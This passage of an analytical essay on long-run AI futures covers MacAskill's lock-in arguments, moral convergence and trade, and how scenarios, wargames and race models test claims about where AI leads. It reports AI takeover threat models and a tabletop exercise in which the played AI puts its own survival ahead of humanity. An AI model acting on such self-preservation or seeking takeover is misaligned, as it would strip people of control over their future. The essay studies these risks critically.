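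It is also uncertain whether rulers would try to entrench their power and beliefs. MacAskill argues that people in power usually want to keep it, citing examples such as the medieval crusade against the Cathars, Stalin's purges and the Khmer Rouge. These are good evidence that rulers try, but weaker evidence that they succeed. The Cathars did disappear, but the Khmer Rouge lost power within four years.

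Most of the mechanisms also rest on the assumption that people will be able to make AI systems reliably do what they want. If the enforcement system has a subtle fault, every stored copy will have it too, so comparing a later version with the original won't reveal it. A lasting state could still result, because a misaligned system could use the same methods to protect its own goals.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ. His estimate is consistent with a one in three chance that this century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing, or with a certainty that it settles some things and leaves most of them open. He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He bases the estimate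 on judgement rather than a model.

His case for expecting a lasting state has the form of a convergence argument, since a dictatorship, a treaty between rivals and a race to settle space could all make the future much harder to change. But they would make different futures permanent. He predicts that the world may settle into a lasting state, and he thinks people should act now because they can influence which one.

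Human extinction might not permanently end civilisation in our part of the universe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this region. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that our part of the universe would stay empty.

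An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation run by AI systems. Someone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the far future must therefore believe that this civilisation would be worse than one run by people. Whether it would be worse depends partly on what each civilisation would come to value.

### Would careful thought lead people to the same values?

If everyone who thought carefully enough ended up with the same good values, it would matter much less who held power. Even a dictator might eventually work out what was best and do it. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this unlikely, but they report in another Forethought essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed it.

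People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement resembles instrumental convergence. Once people have plenty of all three, they may disagree about what to use them for. Someone who cares only about pleasure might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would offer little to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's desires.

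People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

Moral progress gives another reason for hope. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights. If people made these changes because they became wiser, they might keep going in the same direction. But liberal values might instead have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first, or because they suited economies that needed educated workers. If the need for educated workers explains their spread, there is little reason to expect further progress once AI does the work. Oppressed groups also won many of their rights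 by protesting and going on strike. Farmed animals such as chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

AI could help by correcting mistakes. People often disagree about a policy because they expect different results from it, and a superintelligent adviser could tell them who was right. It could also find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. But people would have to want this advice and be willing to follow it. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook.

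Greater wealth might make people more generous, because a person can spend only so much on their own comfort. Moorhouse and MacAskill find little sign of this among billionaires, whose giving amounts to about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no limit.

Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, those facts might strike most people as bizarre, and people might learn them without wanting to act on them. If there are no such facts, nothing guarantees that people who start with different values and reflect in different ways will reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best.

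This argument sets a high standard for agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume, from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small moral disagreements could lose much of that value. If a good future requires only that people prevent misery and let one another live as they choose, much rougher agreement would be enough.

They are also sceptical of the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with AI systems. If something drew people with very different values together, such as the strength of the moral arguments, it might draw AI systems in too. If nothing did, people would probably stay divided. This reasoning is less convincing if rough agreement is enough, because people's bodies, emotions and childhoods are similar to one another's but not to anything AI systems have.

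### Trade instead of agreement

People who never agree about values might still reach a good future by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, each thinks the world has improved.

Trade could achieve much more if groups wanted different parts of the universe. Suppose two groups split 100 galaxies equally. One group owns the Milky Way, wants a pleasant life there, and has little use for its other 49 galaxies. The other group wants as many happy beings as possible, wherever they are. The first group could trade away those 49 galaxies for little in return, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. AI might make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing the contracts.

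But if both groups want to fill every galaxy, each with something different, one can gain only if the other loses. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares mainly about nature.

Threats are a more serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Even if only a few threats were carried out, they could spoil a good future if suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, or matters much more. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The harm would slightly outweigh the good from the other 99%.

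Arguments about trade still made MacAskill more hopeful. He had once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further.

Trade also depends on who has something to offer when the bargaining begins. If a handful of people hold all the power, most moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also ban things that matter enormously to a minority, and competition could keep eroding any agreement people reached. Bargaining early could leave more for everyone else, because people who would be content with a comfortable life today might want whole galaxies once they were rich.

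## Can scenarios, simulations and games test a convergence claim?

Nobody can observe the futures that these arguments describe, so researchers write scenarios, run simulations or ask people to act out the futures in games. If dozens of versions end the same way, whether we can conclude that the real future will too depends on what the versions have in common.

### When agreement between models counts

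Biologists faced this problem in the 1960s. A model of an ecosystem must leave out most of what happens in it, so a surprising result may come from the simplifications. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested building several models that simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*.

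A standard example is a pesticide that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it. In the simplest model, with feeding rates fixed, the pest's average numbers depend only on how fast its predators die, and the predators' average numbers depend only on how fast the pest breeds. Suppose both rates are 50% a year and the spray kills an extra 10% of each species. The predators' death rate rises to 60%, which increases the average number of pests by 20%, while the pest's growth rate falls to 40%, which reduces the average number of predators by 20%. Adding a limit on the pest's food changes the exact figures, but spraying still leaves more pests as long as some predators survive.

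Both versions assume that predators keep the pest in check. In a field with hardly any predators, where only food limits the pest, spraying would reduce its numbers, and the two models' agreement would not reveal this. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made the general objection in 1993 that models sharing a false assumption can all agree on a false result, so their agreement proves little unless we have reason to think that at least one is roughly right. Levins replied that observation has to support the part the models share, while varying the other parts shows that those parts don't matter.

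The useful test is therefore to change the assumption that people doubt and see whether the outcome still follows. Many catastrophe stories assume that alignment fails, so the test for them is to ask what would happen if it succeeded.

### Stories with the same premises

Written scenarios often come from a small circle of people. The team behind *AI 2027* helped shape a later scenario about several rival AI systems, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. Its writers think many of the events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, and that the story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the date. This helps readers see which assumptions the writers consider important. But much the same people worked on both scenarios, so the two are not independent reasons for alarm.

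Adding vivid detail to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break could come about.

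Scenarios can also share an assumption by never mentioning it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions that AI development depends on. None started from a financial bubble or a conflict over computer chips. The reviewers are harsh critics of the field, and they searched only two academic databases, which leave out the books and online essays where much of the debate happens.

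A forecast can leave out conditions that wouldn't change the outcome it predicts. A chip shortage that delays superintelligence by five years matters to a prediction that it will arrive by 2030, but not to a prediction that it would be fatal whenever it arrived. Bareis and colleagues show that writers seldom check such conditions, which is a fair criticism, but they don't show that the conditions would change the outcome.

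For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science built five futures from six major uncertainties, including how capable and how safe AI will be. It deliberately left out any policy response so that officials could test their own policies against each future. If the same harm appeared in all five, that would be a reason to look for a policy that prevents it, not evidence that policy can't prevent it.

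### Forty-three games about an AI race

In a game, the plot depends on several players' choices rather than one writer's. *Intelligence Rising* usually has four teams, two playing governments such as the United States and China and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose up to two policies and decide which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

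The endings varied widely. Good ones almost always needed cooperation between rivals, and a pause before the most advanced AI often prevented catastrophe. In other games, stolen AI models upset the balance late in the game, or a government that was falling behind used force to stop the leader. Gruetzemacher also thinks the race depends heavily on who governs the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The researchers conclude that AI's path isn't predetermined.

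Some recurring patterns came from the rules. In most games, companies developed AI faster than governments could regulate it, but the designers had set up the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. The facilitator also decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. The games are therefore not evidence about whether such a system would be safe, and an ending in which it destroys humanity partly reflects what the facilitator believes.

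The thefts are more informative because players could choose almost any policy, and stealing a rival's model or research secrets was one of their most common choices. But the players were an unusual group. At least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

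Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory for the rest.

These shared beliefs and habits should have made the games end alike, but the games ended differently, which is mild evidence against a single inevitable outcome. Similar endings would have been weaker evidence for one. Still, different endings show only that informed people find several futures believable, and those people could be wrong.

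### Playing out *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and the group still offers them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one. He explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each half-hour round stood for a few months, and that the AI improved at the pace of the original scenario whatever the players did. Dice set the AI's values at the start, and Adler's roll produced one that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity.

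Fast takeoff was therefore a rule of the game, and alignment depended on luck. The exercise can still reveal something about how people might respond to a fast takeoff, but it can't show that one is likely or that an AI would want to survive.

Two later exercises came closer to a proper test. In one, the US government was far more worried and competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government had those qualities while everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. A player who took part in both thought American computing power made the difference, because the United States could offer China a deal better than losing the race, while China had little to offer a country already ahead.

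This suggests that the outcome depends on which government takes the risk seriously, but two games are far too few to be sure. If the choice of government made no difference and humans won half of all games, two games would still end differently half the time. The person playing the AI also drew the AI's goals at random, and the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. To separate these effects, the organisers would have to run each version many times with the same starting date and AI goals.

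Games are better at revealing possibilities that nobody had considered. In another exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it.

### Changing one number at a time

Mathematical models make a test much easier to repeat. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much teams dislike losing. At 0, they don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

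Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. If the leader wins, the runner-up can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). If the runner-up instead cuts its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, it wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. This payoff is larger whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so to keep the runner-up from cutting safety and winning, the leader chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

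The third column of the table shows the resulting chance of disaster. The original model assumes that a team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe. The last column shows the result if even the most careful team has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, and less careful teams have proportionally lower chances.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Disaster if full care works | Disaster if full care usually fails |
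|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 80% |

If taking care prevents disaster, the outcome depends almost entirely on the race, and a bigger lead and friendlier rivals cut the risk from 80% to zero. If care usually fails, the same changes cut the risk only from 96% to 80%, so every version of the race probably ends in disaster. People who agree about how companies compete may therefore disagree about whether different races end the same way only because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

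Making every team more capable by the same amount doesn't change the risk, because only the leader's gap over the second team matters. Adding teams raises the risk only if it narrows that gap, which it usually does. With enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third for two teams and one-sixth for five, so the average risk rises from 67% to 83% if full care works. The paper's most surprising result is that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which could undercut the hope that openness will make a race safer.

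Some models of takeoff, including work by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, depend heavily on a number called *r*. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

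Suppose the first doubling takes three months. A thousandfold improvement, about ten doublings, then takes 19 months if *r* is 1.2 and just over six years if it is 0.8. If the first doubling took six months, both periods would be twice as long, but progress would still speed up in the first case and slow down in the second. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so the model can't yet predict which kind of takeoff to expect. Research on *r* would therefore be more informative than another scenario with a different starting year.

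### Three endings for a race

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts' predictions into three groups. On the *dominance* view, whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower every rival. On the *extinction* view, humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. On the *replacement* view, AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the balance between states.

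People who hold the first two views agree that AI will soon speed up its own development and become overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagree about whether its owners will be able to control it. People who hold the third view mostly doubt that AI will become so powerful. So changing a single assumption can change the predicted outcome, and experts disagree about both assumptions.

In a separate 2025 paper, the same four researchers modelled how countries would behave in such a race. They concluded that it would end in one of three ways: a single superpower dominates the world, a country that is about to lose starts a major war, or everyone loses control of the AI. This conclusion assumes rapid progress, AI that gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and no international agreement that stops its development. If any of these assumptions is false, the race could end differently.

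The model also has three different endings, and an American official might gladly accept the first to avoid the third. For people in a country too small to compete, though, all three could mean losing control of their future, so the model is a stronger argument for convergence from their position than from a superpower's. Amadori and his co-authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Their interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check the model's assumptions, but not a reason to dismiss the model.

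### How to check a set of scenarios

A reader can test a new set of scenarios in five steps:

1. Write down the outcome that the scenarios supposedly share, with a definition and a deadline.
2. List what the writers varied and what they kept the same.
3. Find out which futures they removed, and why.
4. Check whether their sources and advisers are independent of other scenarios.
5. Reverse the most doubtful assumption that they kept the same, and ask whether the outcome survives.

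The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five AI scenarios in 2025. AI progress stalls in one, a few big companies dominate in another, and the rest involve diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff. The press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, makes the convergence claim that all five lead to significant transformation, however capable AI turns out to be.

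The deadline is clear enough, since the scenarios cover about a decade. But the outcome, "significant transformation", has to include both a world where progress has stalled and one where humanity loses control. That is too broad to support a forecast of disaster.

The Centre for Future Generations varied more assumptions than most scenario writers. It used nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether a reliable method of alignment exists. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers, which cover both sides of the two disputes that matter most in this debate, over speed and alignment. But the Centre had begun with 25 candidate questions and dropped 16, including whether people would adopt AI quickly and whether there would be a global economic crisis. It considered adoption mostly a result of the other factors.

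The centre then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule removed futures where powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because the writers thought these less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. Excluding one pair of answers removes a quarter of the grid, so this rule removed 128 combinations, which were some of the more reassuring ones. The centre also chose not to give probabilities, so the share of scenarios that end badly can't be used to estimate the chance of a bad ending.

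The set is also not independent of *AI 2027*. The set's writers consulted experts including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from that project, and used its projections of computing power as an upper limit. Outside advice did make the endings more varied. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but the writers added a second ending after experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead. This change shows how much the original ending had depended on the writers' judgement.

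Quick adoption is probably the most doubtful assumption that all five stories share. If AI progress stalls and most employers take thirty years to reorganise their work around the systems they already have, the next decade could look fairly ordinary, and the transformation would not arrive by the claim's deadline. Factories were similarly slow to reorganise around electric motors. Slow adoption is harder to believe now that more than a billion people use AI, although chatting with an AI system changes much less than rebuilding a company around one. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 also makes the stalled scenario less likely than it was when the centre published it. Both developments are much stronger evidence for the forecast of transformation than the agreement between the five stories is.
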